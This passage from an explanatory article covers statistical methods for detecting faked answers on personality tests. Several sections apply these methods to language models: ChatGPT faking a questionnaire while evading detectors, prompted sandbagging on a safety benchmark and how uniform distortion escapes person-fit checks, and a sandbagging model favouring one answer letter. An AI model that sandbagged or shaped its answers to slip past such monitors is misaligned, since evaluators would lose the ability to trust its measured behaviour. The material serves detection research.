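But a person who knows 24 of the real terms and claims only one invented term scores −0.27, so knowledge also raises the score. That may be why bias scores rise with cognitive ability, a problem that the test publisher Hogrefe raises in its 2025 white paper *Faking Personality Assessment*. An employer that rejects high scorers could be rejecting some of its brightest applicants.

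Hoffmann and colleagues asked 432 participants, mostly students, to answer either honestly or as if applying for a job. Participants posing as applicants for a science journalism job overclaimed more than the honest group (d = 1.14), and so did those posing as applicants for a psychotherapist job (d = 0.89). If the scores were roughly normal, a cut-off on the overclaiming questionnaire that wrongly flagged 10% of the honest group would catch about 60% of the pretend journalists and just over half of the pretend psychotherapists. The questionnaire was worse at showing who faked most. Among the pretend applicants, overclaiming correlated at only about 0.2 with the number of extreme, flattering answers they gave on two personality scales.

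The terms also have to suit the job. Hoffmann and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which overclaiming was associated with other signs of faking only when the terms were relevant to the work. Their own comparison of the two jobs supports this weakly. General knowledge mattered more for the journalists, but they overclaimed only slightly more than the psychotherapists (d = 0.21).

### Honest people with high scores

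An applicant who claims never to take other people's things may be lying or telling the truth. Desirability scores partly reflect real conscientiousness and emotional stability. Hogrefe adds agreeableness, citing *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection* and Li and Bagger's 2006 meta-analysis of research using the BIDR.

Correlations between questionnaires can't show whether validity scales detect faking, because someone who fakes the validity scale probably fakes the conscientiousness scale too. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence beyond self-reports. A 2016 meta-analysis by Connelly and Chang compared self-descriptions with ratings by people who knew the respondents. It found that BIDR scores partly reflect a flattering style of self-description, but reflect real traits more. Friends may flatter the respondents too, though, which would make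 an exaggerated self-description look accurate.

Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, used behaviour instead. They pooled 41 samples, with 8,980 people who had completed a desirability scale and played an economic game. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The researchers reasoned that high scorers should give more than others if they are virtuous and less if they are only pretending. The correlation between desirability scores and generosity was 0.04, and they concluded that the scales do not clearly measure either bias or virtue.

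Their prediction about pretenders is open to question. If selfish and generous people exaggerate equally often, a perfect measure of exaggeration would not correlate with giving. A correlation near zero therefore counts against the view that the scales measure virtue, but it doesn't refute the idea that they measure faking. Scores also correlated slightly more with giving when the money was imaginary (0.07) than when it was real (0.02), as one would expect if high scorers like to look generous when it costs them nothing.

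A study in the same collection shows why the dispute is unsettled. Müller and Moshagen (2019) had 460 people play the dictator game for both imaginary and real money. The higher people scored on impression management, the more their imaginary gifts exceeded their real ones. That looks like faking, but high scorers also cheated less on another task, which suggests they are honest. Uziel (2014), in *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception*, proposes a third interpretation, that high scorers have good self-control around other people. Such people might well cheat less and also take care to look generous.

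*Do social desirability scales measure dishonesty?* (2021) tested the scales more directly by having participants think aloud as they answered while judges rated their honesty. The judges rated desirable answers as slightly less honest than others, but still fairly honest overall. People's total scores on the desirability scale were unrelated to how honestly they answered the personality items, which is what an employer would use the scale to find out.

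### Correcting the scores

Some testers use a validity scale to adjust the other scores instead of rejecting anyone. The usual method estimates how much a trait score rises with impression management and subtracts that amount from the scores of people high in impression management. On the invented conscientiousness scale, which has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation of 0.43 that Rosse and colleagues found among applicants gives a correction of 0.43 × 5, or about 2.2 points, for every standard deviation of impression management above the average.

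An honest applicant who really is scrupulous, and scores two standard deviations above average on impression management, loses 4.3 points in the correction. A faker who adds five points to their conscientiousness score but admits to gossiping and speeding gets an average impression management score and loses nothing. The correction therefore increases the faker's unfair advantage over the honest applicant from five points to 9.3.

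Corrections work better on group averages than on individual scores, because a group that is faking will usually score higher on both scales. Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999), in *Social Desirability Corrections in Personality Measurement*, found that correction failed to recover the scores people would have had by answering honestly. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss had already found that it doesn't help predict performance either. Hogrefe cites later reviews in which corrections either made no meaningful difference or made predictions worse.

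### How many of the people flagged are honest

Suppose that an employer gives up on corrections and simply flags high scorers. Let π be the share of applicants who fake, s the share of fakers that the scale flags, and α the share of honest applicants that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are honest is

(1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + πs)

The table applies this to 1,000 applicants, using a scale that flags 60% of fakers and 10% of honest people. The overclaiming questionnaire was about that accurate with the pretend journalists.

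| | 25% fake | 1% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakers flagged | 150 | 6 |
| Honest people flagged | 75 | 99 |
| Fakers missed | 100 | 4 |
| Honest people as a share of those flagged | 33% | 94% |

About a third of the people flagged by the same scale are honest in the first case, and nearly all are in the second. An employer who wanted no more than 5% of flagged applicants to be honest, while still catching 60% of fakers, would need a scale that flags no more than about 1% of honest applicants if a quarter of all applicants fake, or about one in 3,000 if only 1% fake. Rejecting everyone flagged in the first case would also leave 100 fakers among the remaining 775 applicants, or 13%.

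An employer could make a flag more likely to be correct by checking only the top scorers, where fakers are concentrated. In the earlier example of a firm that hires the top 10%, fakers made up 64% of those hired. If the firm applied the same scale to that group alone, only about 9 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. But this assumes a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the rate would probably be higher in this group, because honest people at the top of a conscientiousness ranking are the most likely to claim rare virtues truthfully. If the scale flagged 30% of them, honest people would make up 22% of those flagged, and the employer would reject some of its best candidates.

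For these reasons, ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) describes detection tools as better suited to research than to high-stakes decisions. Hogrefe advises employers to retest people with suspicious scores or interpret the scores cautiously, rather than exclude anyone or correct the scores. Hogrefe has long relied on detection tools in its own tests, so it has no obvious interest in understating their value.

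### The case from clinics and courts

Clinical and forensic psychologists have better reasons to trust validity scales. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) describes how they check these scales first and, if the scores are too high, treat the rest of the profile as uninterpretable. Test developers set the thresholds using comparison groups, including patients and people in forensic settings.

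Psychologists in these settings often suspect people of exaggerating an illness, for example to get compensation or a lighter sentence. The F scale alone can mislead them, because people who are really ill often score high on it too. Test developers therefore added a scale called Fp, made up of problems that even psychiatric patients rarely report. Honest and faked answers should overlap less on these items than on a list of virtues. Exaggeration may also be common enough here to make a flag meaningful. A psychologist can then interview the person, read medical records and repeat the test, so a mistaken flag doesn't automatically lead to an injustice.

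Little of this carries over to hiring. An employer with 500 online applications can't investigate each flag, and a rejected applicant will probably never learn of the mistake. The overlap with real virtue is also a problem whenever people have a reason to look good, in court as well as in hiring. A parent in a custody dispute who claims an improbably blameless life may be telling the truth. The experimental evidence that desirability scales detect this kind of faking is also inconsistent. Lanz and colleagues cite some studies in which the Marlowe-Crowne scale did better than the BIDR, and another in which only the BIDR worked.

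### ChatGPT against two detectors

Applicants can now have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, including the validity scale. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Both were given a job description and told to make the best possible impression. Across two experiments, the study tried to detect faking with an impression management scale and an overclaiming questionnaire. It also compared results with and without coaching, which meant telling respondents that the test contained tools for detecting faking.

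Without coaching, ChatGPT didn't consistently get better personality scores than the people did. Coaching barely lowered impression management scores for either group. It did reduce ChatGPT's overclaiming, and Hogrefe reports that ChatGPT and the human fakers then no longer differed meaningfully on that measure. The measure may still catch both if honest people score much lower. But the study compared ChatGPT only with human fakers, so it doesn't show how many honest applicants either measure would wrongly flag.

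The 100 runs also came from a single chatbot and are less varied than 100 people, so another model might behave quite differently. Overclaiming has one advantage as a measure, because a claim to know "Randel herb" is false no matter who makes it, while it is hard to say what would make "I don't gossip" true or false of a chatbot. But language models sometimes confidently describe things that don't exist even when there is no incentive to exaggerate, so a high overclaiming score could come from ordinary error. The drop after coaching suggests that ChatGPT could at least partly control its claims, though it might also have become more cautious about every unfamiliar term.

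### Validity checks for language models

Cacioli adapted the clinical scales to check whether a model's confidence in its answers is informative. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct. The new L index is the share of wrong answers that a model keeps, and K is the share of wrong answers it bets on. F is the share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models keep their answers, and Fp is the share of its correct answers that it withdraws. A fifth index shows whether a model withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones, and a sixth shows whether it nearly always makes the same choice.

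Cacioli judged four models invalid. Qwen 80B Think kept 97% of its wrong answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 95%. Gemini and the small Gemma 1B both withdrew correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew about 95% of its correct answers. Cacioli also correlated each model's decisions to keep an answer with whether the answer was right. The correlations for the 16 other models were modest, averaging 0.18, but mostly significant. Three of the four invalid models had correlations close to zero.

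The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of −0.80. Cacioli counts it among the models whose confidence carries little or no information, but a correlation that strong is highly informative. Swapping R1's "keep" and "withdraw" choices would produce the most informative confidence signal of all 20 models. R1 may have misunderstood the instruction, or its training may have distorted its answers. The indices show only that its choices can't be taken at face value.

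Cacioli doesn't claim that the indices detect motives, and they couldn't. A model that deliberately got a quarter of the questions wrong, and then withdrew those answers, would look like an excellent judge of its own accuracy. A simulated respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random also passed the screening, although the correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct would have revealed this. A pass applies only to the test format used, since 12 of the 20 models had different validity profiles depending on whether they judged a question before or after answering it.

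In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models the 567 true-or-false statements of the MMPI-2 and had them answer as invented characters, introduced by short descriptions. They excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" 96% of the time, a pattern that showed up on the TRIN scale. Models with a VRIN score above 80, the traditional limit for people, produced untrustworthy results because their answers to items on the same scale no longer agreed. This check is useful but partly circular, since VRIN itself measures whether answers agree.

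Both scales again detect uninformative answers and not strategy. A model that consistently presented a flattering character would pass. The MMPI's Lie and Defensiveness scales are the ones that should catch it, but Vasiliuk and colleagues converted raw scores to a standard scale using the average for language models:

T = 50 + 10 × (x − μ) / σ

Here x is a model's raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across 41 models. If every model exaggerated its virtues by the same amount, μ would rise equally, and no T score would change. The scale can therefore show that one model is more defensive than others, but not that models in general are defensive. Even a difference between models is hard to interpret, because Defensiveness scores correlated strongly with results on safety and reasoning benchmarks. A model's score may partly reflect its safety training, just as an applicant's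 may partly reflect actual good conduct.

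## Can an improbable pattern of answers reveal a faker?

An improbable pattern of answers can reveal someone who fakes some questions and answers the rest honestly, but not someone who fakes every question to the same degree. Psychologists look for such patterns with person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a person's answers are under a fitted IRT model. In a US Army experiment, one such statistic flagged about half of the coached fakers and a quarter of the uncoached ones, but it also wrongly flagged 5% of honest respondents. Among language models, a person-fit statistic flagged at least 90% of those that distorted selected answers, but only 35% of those that distorted all of them.

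### Two applicants with the same score

A total score ignores which statements a person agreed with. Suppose two applicants each agree with three of the five invented statements below. P is the probability that an honest person with the applicants' trait level agrees with a statement, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Statement | P | ln P | ln(1 − P) | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
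| I keep most of my promises | 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.33 | 0.43 |
| I finish most of what I start | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| I keep my desk tidy | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 | 0.04 |
| I plan each week in advance | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.51 | −0.67 | 0.04 |
| I check all my work three times | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.50 | 0.31 |

One applicant agrees with the top three statements, giving the pattern 11100. The other agrees with the bottom three (00111), claiming to check all their work three times but denying that they keep most of their promises. If the statements discriminate equally, the two-parameter model estimates the same trait level for both applicants, because the estimate then depends only on the number of statements each agreed with.

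The log-likelihood of a pattern, l, is the sum of ln P for each statement the person agrees with and ln(1 − P) for each one they reject. It is −1.57 for 11100 and −6.95 for 00111, so the second pattern is 216 times less likely than the first. But l alone can't measure how odd a pattern is, because it also falls as a test gets longer. Drasgow and Levine (1984) therefore put it on a standard scale in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*.

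To do this, they needed the value of l to expect from an honest person. Such a person agrees with a statement with probability P, which contributes ln P, and otherwise contributes ln(1 − P). The expected total is

E = Σ[P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

The two possible contributions of a statement differ by ln P − ln(1 − P), which equals ln[P/(1 − P)]. A yes-or-no answer has variance P(1 − P), and the model assumes that the answers are independent once the trait level is fixed, so the variances add up:

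V = ΣP(1 − P)[ln(P/(1 − P))]²

The person-fit statistic is then

l_z = (l − E)/√V

Here E = −2.67 and V = 1.13. The orderly pattern has l_z = (−1.57 + 2.67)/√1.13 ≈ +1.03, and the odd one has l_z = (−6.95 + 2.67)/√1.13 ≈ −4.03. A low value means the answers are less probable than expected under the model. On a long test, l_z should roughly follow a standard normal curve, so a cut-off of −1.64 should flag about 5% of honest people.

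The variance column also shows that nearly all the evidence comes from statements that the person should find very easy or very hard to agree with. Statements that the person would accept about half the time contribute almost nothing, since neither answer is surprising.

### Estimating the trait from the same answers

The example treats P as known. In practice, a tester has to estimate the trait, θ, from the same answers that l_z is meant to check. The estimate moves towards the trait level that makes those answers most likely, which hides some of the misfit. As a result, l_z varies less than a standard normal score, and a fixed cut-off flags too few people. *lz Person-Fit Index to Identify Misfit Students With Achievement Test Data* reports this problem in 20 real exams, with more than 3,200 college students.

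Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it by a shorter route, which replaces V with

V* = V − Var(θ̂) × (ΣP′ ln[P/(1 − P)])²

where θ̂ is the trait estimate, Var(θ̂) is its sampling variance and P′ is the rate at which P rises with θ. Since the subtracted term can't be negative, the formula explains why simulations had always found too little variation in l_z.

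The correction hardly matters for the two applicants above, lowering V only from 1.13 to 1.08. But Sinharay shows that the reduction grows as the trait moves away from the average. If all five statements have a discrimination of 1, V falls from 1.50 to 0.46 for a person two standard deviations higher. An uncorrected cut-off of −1.64 would then flag roughly one honest person in 700 instead of one in 20. Five statements are too few for these figures to be exact, but the direction of the error makes fakers harder to detect, because the uncorrected statistic is weakest at the high trait levels they imitate.

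Sinharay also argues that one adjustment, which textbooks and software had copied from Snijders's article, is unnecessary. In simulated 12-item tests with a common method of estimating the trait, dropping the adjustment cut the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 1.2%, closer to the target of 1%. The gain is small, but Sinharay points out that a false accusation of test fraud has severe consequences, and advises testers to combine person-fit statistics with other evidence, such as follow-up interviews.

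Even a corrected statistic depends on a sound model of honest answering. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* reports simulations in which the wrong IRT model greatly inflated false alarms at particular trait levels. Fakers in the data are also a problem, because aberrant answers distort the estimates of both items and people and make l_z less effective, as *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* explains. The paper proposes a procedure that refines the trait estimates in repeated rounds. A test publisher that fitted its model to job applicants, many of whom exaggerate, would treat some exaggeration as normal.

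### Thirty-six indices

The simplest of the many alternatives to l_z is to count the pairs of statements in which a person accepts the harder one but rejects the easier one. If five statements are ordered from easiest to hardest and 1 means "accepted", the pattern 11100 has no such pairs and 00111 has six, the most possible for someone who accepts three of the five.

In 2003 George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics, and one called H^T outperformed many of the others. It measures how closely a person's answers follow the same order of difficulty as everyone else's, and it is near zero for someone who answers at random. Linacre writes in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic* that Karabatsos found a cut-off of 0.22 worked best, but Linacre suspects that the right value depends on the test and that finding it may take a small simulation each time.

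In a later simulation, *Adjusted Rasch person fit statistics*, H^T detected aberrant patterns substantially better than four model-based statistics on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10, which is about the length of many personality scales. A better index also doesn't help much if the faker's answers follow the expected order, because l_z, H^T and the simple count all measure departures from that order.

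### Why consistent faking looks like a high trait

Most fakers have little reason to produce a pattern like 00111. For example, an applicant who pretends to check everything three times is unlikely to deny keeping promises.

l_z also fails to flag the earlier applicant who is at θ = −1 but answers every item as if at θ = 1. It compares the answers only with those expected at the estimated level, which is about 1.

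Faking may even make a pattern look more consistent. Suppose that one of the two applicants above had agreed with all five statements. At their honest trait level, this pattern has a probability of only 3% and an l_z of −0.65. But the honest level is unknown when the test is scored. At a level two standard deviations higher, again with a discrimination of 1, the same five answers have a probability of 47% and an l_z of +0.70.

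Selective faking can produce an improbable pattern of answers, but only if it disturbs the order of difficulty. Suppose a longer test has 20 easy statements and 20 hard ones, all with a discrimination of 1. An applicant answering honestly would accept each easy statement with probability 0.8 and each hard one with probability 0.2. To fake a statement, the applicant answers as someone two standard deviations higher on the trait would, which raises the two probabilities to 0.97 and 0.65. The table shows roughly what the tester would see, without Snijders's correction.

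| Statements faked | Rise in estimated trait (standard deviations) | Typical l_z |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| The 20 hard ones | 1.4 | −2.7 |
| The 20 easy ones | 0.5 | +1.6 |
| Ten easy and ten hard | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A check for improbable patterns would be likely to flag only applicants who inflate their answers to the hard statements and leave the easy ones alone. Inflating only the easy ones makes the answers look more orderly than honest ones. Inflating all answers equally raises the score most and leaves no sign of faking in the pattern.

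Faked answers from real people can be about as orderly as honest ones. In *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests*, Liu and Zhang (2020) had Chinese students complete 20-item scales of conscientiousness and neuroticism twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they really wanted. They fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to each set of answers separately. For conscientiousness, 17 items fitted the model well in the honest condition and 18 in the faked one. For neuroticism, 20 items fitted well in the honest condition and 19 in the faked one.

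The students faked only a little, however, raising their conscientiousness scores by 0.24 standard deviations. Bolder faking might have fitted less well. Some items also moved on the trait scale relative to the others. "Finish what I start" barely moved, while "Don't put my mind on the task at hand" shifted a long way. A tester who kept the item values from honest responses could in principle use such shifts to detect faking, but they were statistically significant for only three of the 16 conscientiousness items that Liu and Zhang analysed.

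### Recruits who faked on instruction

Zickar and Drasgow tried to exploit that kind of unevenness in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement* (1996). The US Army had asked 324 people to answer a personality inventory honestly and 550 to present themselves in a good light. Another 550 got the same request and were coached with feedback on three practice items. The coached group scored about one standard deviation above the honest group, and the uncoached fakers scored about half a standard deviation above it.

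Zickar and Drasgow didn't use l_z, which looks for any departure from the model. They compared how probable a person's answers were under two explicit models:

LR = P(answers if faking) / P(answers if honest)

Under the faking model, people answer the fakeable items as if their trait level were half a standard deviation higher, and answer the rest honestly. The researchers identified the fakeable items by comparing small groups of honest and coached people, and left those people out of the main test. On average, 41% of a scale's items were fakeable.

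A ratio like this is the most powerful test if both models are right. In the five-statement example, suppose that only the last two statements are fakeable and that fakers answer them as if their trait level were two standard deviations higher. A faker is then 6.7 times as likely to agree with all five as an honest person at the same trait level, although that pattern's l_z of −0.65 would not raise suspicion. But the tester doesn't know the trait level, and an honest person with a higher one could give the same answers.

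The table compares the Army results for this index, averaged over pairs of scales, with those for the inventory's own 13-item social desirability scale.

| False alarms | Coached, IRT index | Coached, desirability scale | Uncoached, IRT index | Uncoached, desirability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 14% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 53% | 62% | 26% | 28% |

The IRT index was clearly better when false alarms had to be very rare, and slightly worse when they could be more common. Zickar and Drasgow concluded that neither method was powerful enough for most practical uses. They also noticed that the share of fakeable items matters, because fakers barely differ from anyone else when too few items can be faked, and look like honest people with high scores when too many can.

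The result probably overstates how well l_z works. *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* examined an ability test and found that, when false alarms were rare, a standardised likelihood index caught only about 65% as many cheaters as the best possible index. In *Using Appropriateness Measurement*, Holt tried two popular indices on people who had been told either to fake or to answer honestly. The groups' average scores differed, but the indices couldn't tell them apart. Ferrando and Chico compared person-fit indices with detection scales in 2001, and by 2013 Ferrando had co-authored a procedure designed specifically for faking, like Zickar and Drasgow's.

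Removing people with improbable answers doesn't seem to help an employer much either. Conijn, Emons and Sijtsma (2014), in *Statistic lz based person-fit methods for non-cognitive multiscale measures*, found that between 4% and 17% of real answer patterns didn't fit, but that removing them hardly improved the validity of the scores. Schmitt, Cortina and Whitney (1993), in *Appropriateness fit and criterion-related validity*, also found that an l_z-type index for single tests had little effect on criterion validity, though an index that combined several tests was more promising. One would expect this if most of the people removed are careless or unusual and the consistent fakers stay in.

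A flag needn't lead to rejection. *Person Fit Statistics* quotes a 2001 review by Meijer and Sijtsma, who suggest that testers could estimate the trait from the parts of the test that fit, retest the person, or decide that the error is too small to matter.

### Language models that overdo caution

Safety benchmarks suit this method better than short personality scales because they have hundreds of items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Here a safe answer replaces agreement, θ is how safely a model answers a given benchmark, and b is how hard a prompt is to answer safely.

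The researchers found that the benchmarks measure more than one kind of safety. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. A person-fit statistic based on a single trait would flag an ordinary mixture of strengths as misfit, so the researchers looked for distortion within one benchmark, HarmBench, using 196 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

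To create known cases of faking, the researchers told a model in the prompt that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, although the model hides its usual behavior by looking safer, much as an applicant does when faking good. In uniform runs, the instruction applied to every request. In targeted runs, it applied only to the category of harm in which the model was weakest, and in triggered runs, only to requests containing a certain phrase. Each version used a plain instruction, a persona or an incentive.

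The detector had no honest answers from the suspect model. It flagged any run with an l_z at or below −0.87, a cutoff Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose because 10% of 171 models without the special prompts fell below it. The 10% point on a standard normal curve is −1.28, so a tester who used that cutoff instead would have flagged too few models. The table shows the runs that the detector caught.

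| Distortion | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The theory predicts this contrast between selective and uniform distortion. A model that becomes stricter about everything resembles an honest model that is naturally strict. But a model that refuses hard requests in one category while complying with easier ones elsewhere doesn't resemble a model with any single trait level. The incentive prompt is an exception, perhaps because models applied it unevenly.

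Each cell has only 10 or 11 runs, so the percentages are uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% would be about 75% to 97%. The result doesn't seem to depend on using all 196 items, though. With 100 items and the plain prompt, the detector caught all 11 targeted runs and one of the 11 uniform ones.

These rates are far above those for the Army's uncoached fakers. One likely reason is test length. A selective faker's typical l_z grows with the square root of the number of items, so it should be about three times as large with 196 items as with 20. The prompts also called for a drastic change, whereas people who want to look good may hold back.

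### Comparison with past scores

Uniform distortion is easier to detect by comparing a model's estimated θ with an earlier estimate than by examining its pattern of answers. It raised estimated θ by a median of 1.69, while the selective kinds raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore re-estimated θ from 40 items and flagged a run if the change from the same model's earlier estimate was larger than 40 items could produce by chance. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed. Together, this check and l_z caught 94 to 97% of the runs for each kind of distortion.

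The 10% false-alarm rate is for l_z alone, however, and a second check can only add to it. If few models sandbag, even a 10% rate would make most flags wrong.

More fundamentally, the comparison needs an honest earlier score. It would show no change in a model that had distorted its answers equally both times, a limitation it shares with Hogan and colleagues' study of people who reapplied for a job. The cut-off for l_z has a similar weakness because it treats the 171 ordinary models as honest. If all of them recognised HarmBench and behaved a little better on it, the norm would include that improvement.

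A change in θ doesn't prove sandbagging either, because companies sometimes alter a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's answers had changed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark in two months, when they expected 2.0% from ordinary variation. For such cases, they propose a third check, which compares a model's answers with stored ones item by item. It correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models in a trial.

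The researchers acknowledge that they tested only models prompted to distort their answers. A model that had learned to sandbag through training might be harder to catch, especially if it varied its answers to avoid detection. According to the theory, it could evade l_z by shifting all its answers by the same amount, though a comparison with honest past scores would still expose it.

### A favourite letter

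Some distortion is much cruder than any of this. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, asked three small models to underperform on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options from A to J. The aim was to see whether a model that underperforms favours certain positions in the list. Cacioli measured this with normalised entropy:

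H = −Σp ln p / ln 10

where p is the share of answers that go to each letter. H is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one.

Only Llama-3-8B clearly followed the instruction. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and H fell from 0.972 to 0.681 because it chose E for about half of the questions. Cacioli then rotated the options so that different answers appeared at E, and the model still chose E half the time. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E, far more than without the instruction, and 4.3% right when the correct answer was at A.

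The other two models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy, and their entropy hardly changed. Cacioli's main preregistered test was also inconclusive. It required Llama to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, but Llama did so on 37.3%. Llama favoured E overall, but whether it chose E on a given question depended partly on the question's content.

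Like l_z, this check needs only the answers, and it could catch a model whose total score looks plausible. But nobody knows how often it would raise a false alarm, since other unusual prompts may also push a small model towards one letter. The check also depends on the model taking a shortcut, and a model capable enough to pick a believable wrong answer to each question could spread those answers evenly across the ten letters.

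## Can a statistical model separate faked answers from honest ones?

Statistical models can estimate roughly how much faking a set of answers contains, and the best ones bring applicants' scores slightly closer to the scores the same people get when they answer honestly. They are much less reliable at classifying single answers. In simulations, a 2026 model that uses response times put only 63% of answers in the right category. Researchers can also rarely tell from the answers alone which category is the faked one, so they have to define faking beforehand, using either answers from a setting where nothing is at stake or ratings of how desirable each answer looks.

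### Shift and mixture

In a shift model, the trait and faking both influence every answer, as if the person's trait level had risen. In a mixture model, each answer comes either from an honest process or from a faking process. If π is the probability of faking, then

P(answer) = π × P(answer | faking) + (1 − π) × P(answer | honest)

The probability π can apply to a whole person, who then fakes everything or nothing, or to a single answer.

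A mixture model, in which only some people fake, can be hard to tell apart from a model in which everyone shifts their answers. If a group of applicants are all at θ = −1, each has a 0.39 chance of honestly agreeing with "I always finish what I start". If half of them instead answer as people at θ = 1 would, with a 0.93 chance of agreeing, 66% of the group will agree. But 66% would also agree if everyone shifted upwards by 0.74 standard deviations. A second item with the same properties helps distinguish the models, because fakers tend to agree with both items. Under the mixture, 51% of the group agree with both, compared with 43% under the shift.

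But real applicants differ in conscientiousness, which also makes some people agree with both items and others with neither. The extra agreement could therefore come from faking or from these differences.

Research on how people fake gives each kind of model some support. In an experiment cited in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser, 2025), Robie, Brown and Beaty (2007) asked people to think aloud while taking a personality test as applicants. Some thought only about themselves, some only about the ideal applicant, and some about both. But Ziegler and others (2015) concluded that faking is mainly a matter of degree.

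### Classes that nobody defined beforehand

Zickar, Gibby and Robie (2004) used a mixture model to sort job applicants into classes without specifying what the classes should look like. *Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, 2026) reports that they found three. The classes differed in their thresholds, the trait levels at which people move from one answer category to the next. Zickar and his colleagues interpreted the classes as honest respondents, slight fakers and extreme fakers.

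The researchers may be right to interpret the classes as faking, but the analysis shows only that applicants use the scale in different ways. Similar models often find two classes in other questionnaire data, and researchers usually interpret one as people who prefer the ends of the scale whatever the question. Such a person looks like an extreme faker on an item where "strongly agree" is the most desirable answer.

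### Frick's Faking Mixture Model

Frick avoids this problem by using the same people's answers from a low-stakes setting. The Faking Mixture Model applies to forced-choice questions, where people rank several statements by how well each describes them. A block of three statements has six possible rankings. Fakers will tend to choose the ranking that looks best, unless all six look equally good.

Let p₁ to p₆ be the probabilities that a faker chooses each ranking. The model measures how far they depart from an even spread:

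S = Σ(pᵣ − 1/6)²

The probability that a person fakes the block is then

P(fake) = Φ(t + Φ⁻¹(S))

where t is the person's faking trait, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If fakers choose all six rankings equally often, S is 0 and Φ⁻¹(S) is minus infinity, so the probability of faking is zero for any value of t.

Now suppose that fakers choose one ranking with probability 0.70 and each of the other five with probability 0.06. This gives

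S = (0.70 − 0.167)² + 5 × (0.06 − 0.167)² ≈ 0.34

For a person with t = 0, the probability of faking the block is also 0.34, because Φ and Φ⁻¹ cancel. For a person with t = 1, it is Φ(1 − 0.41), or about 0.72.

The zero for a perfectly balanced block follows from assuming that people answer honestly when no ranking looks better than another. Frick acknowledges that they might instead search harder for small differences in desirability.

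To judge whether someone faked a particular block, one also has to know how they would have answered it honestly. Suppose that a person with t = 0 chooses the favoured ranking, and that they would honestly choose it 20% of the time. The probability that they faked is

(0.34 × 0.70) / (0.34 × 0.70 + 0.66 × 0.20) ≈ 0.64

If they would honestly choose it 60% of the time, the same answer has only a 0.38 probability of being faked. Frick therefore first estimates each person's traits from their low-stakes rankings, using a Thurstonian model (a standard way to score rankings). She then calculates the probabilities of their honest answers before fitting the mixture model.

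In simulations with 500 respondents and 20 blocks, the estimates of what fakers prefer had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true values. Individuals' faking traits were harder to estimate accurately when people differed little in how much they faked.

Frick then used data from 1,244 people who had completed a 20-block questionnaire honestly and again as if applying for a master's programme in psychology. About half had a version in which the statements in each block were similarly desirable, and the others had a version in which seven of the blocks each contained an especially attractive statement. If the model works, those seven blocks should be easier to fake, and all seven were.

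Even the matched blocks were easy to fake. Fakers agreed that "I like to talk to strangers" should come first in one block and that "I love big parties" should come last in another. Frick estimated that an average participant had about an 83% chance of faking even the most resistant block. Everyone was told to fake, so real applicants would probably fake much less.

The participants' faking traits also varied so little that Frick advises against using the individual estimates. The model is meant to find weak blocks in a questionnaire, and the experiment supports that use much better than it supports catching fakers.

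Employers rarely have honest answers from their applicants. Frick suggests estimating the blocks' properties from an experiment in which volunteers are told to fake, then applying those estimates to real applicants. This would work only if applicants prefer the same rankings as the volunteers, which is doubtful because applicants adapt their faking more closely to the job.

### Using desirability ratings

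Another way to define faking beforehand is to ask people which answers would impress an employer. Seitz and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 with a shift model for rating scales, the multidimensional nominal response model. On a seven-point scale with categories numbered k = 0 to 6, each category has a strength

vₖ = a × k × θ + f × dₖ × η + cₖ

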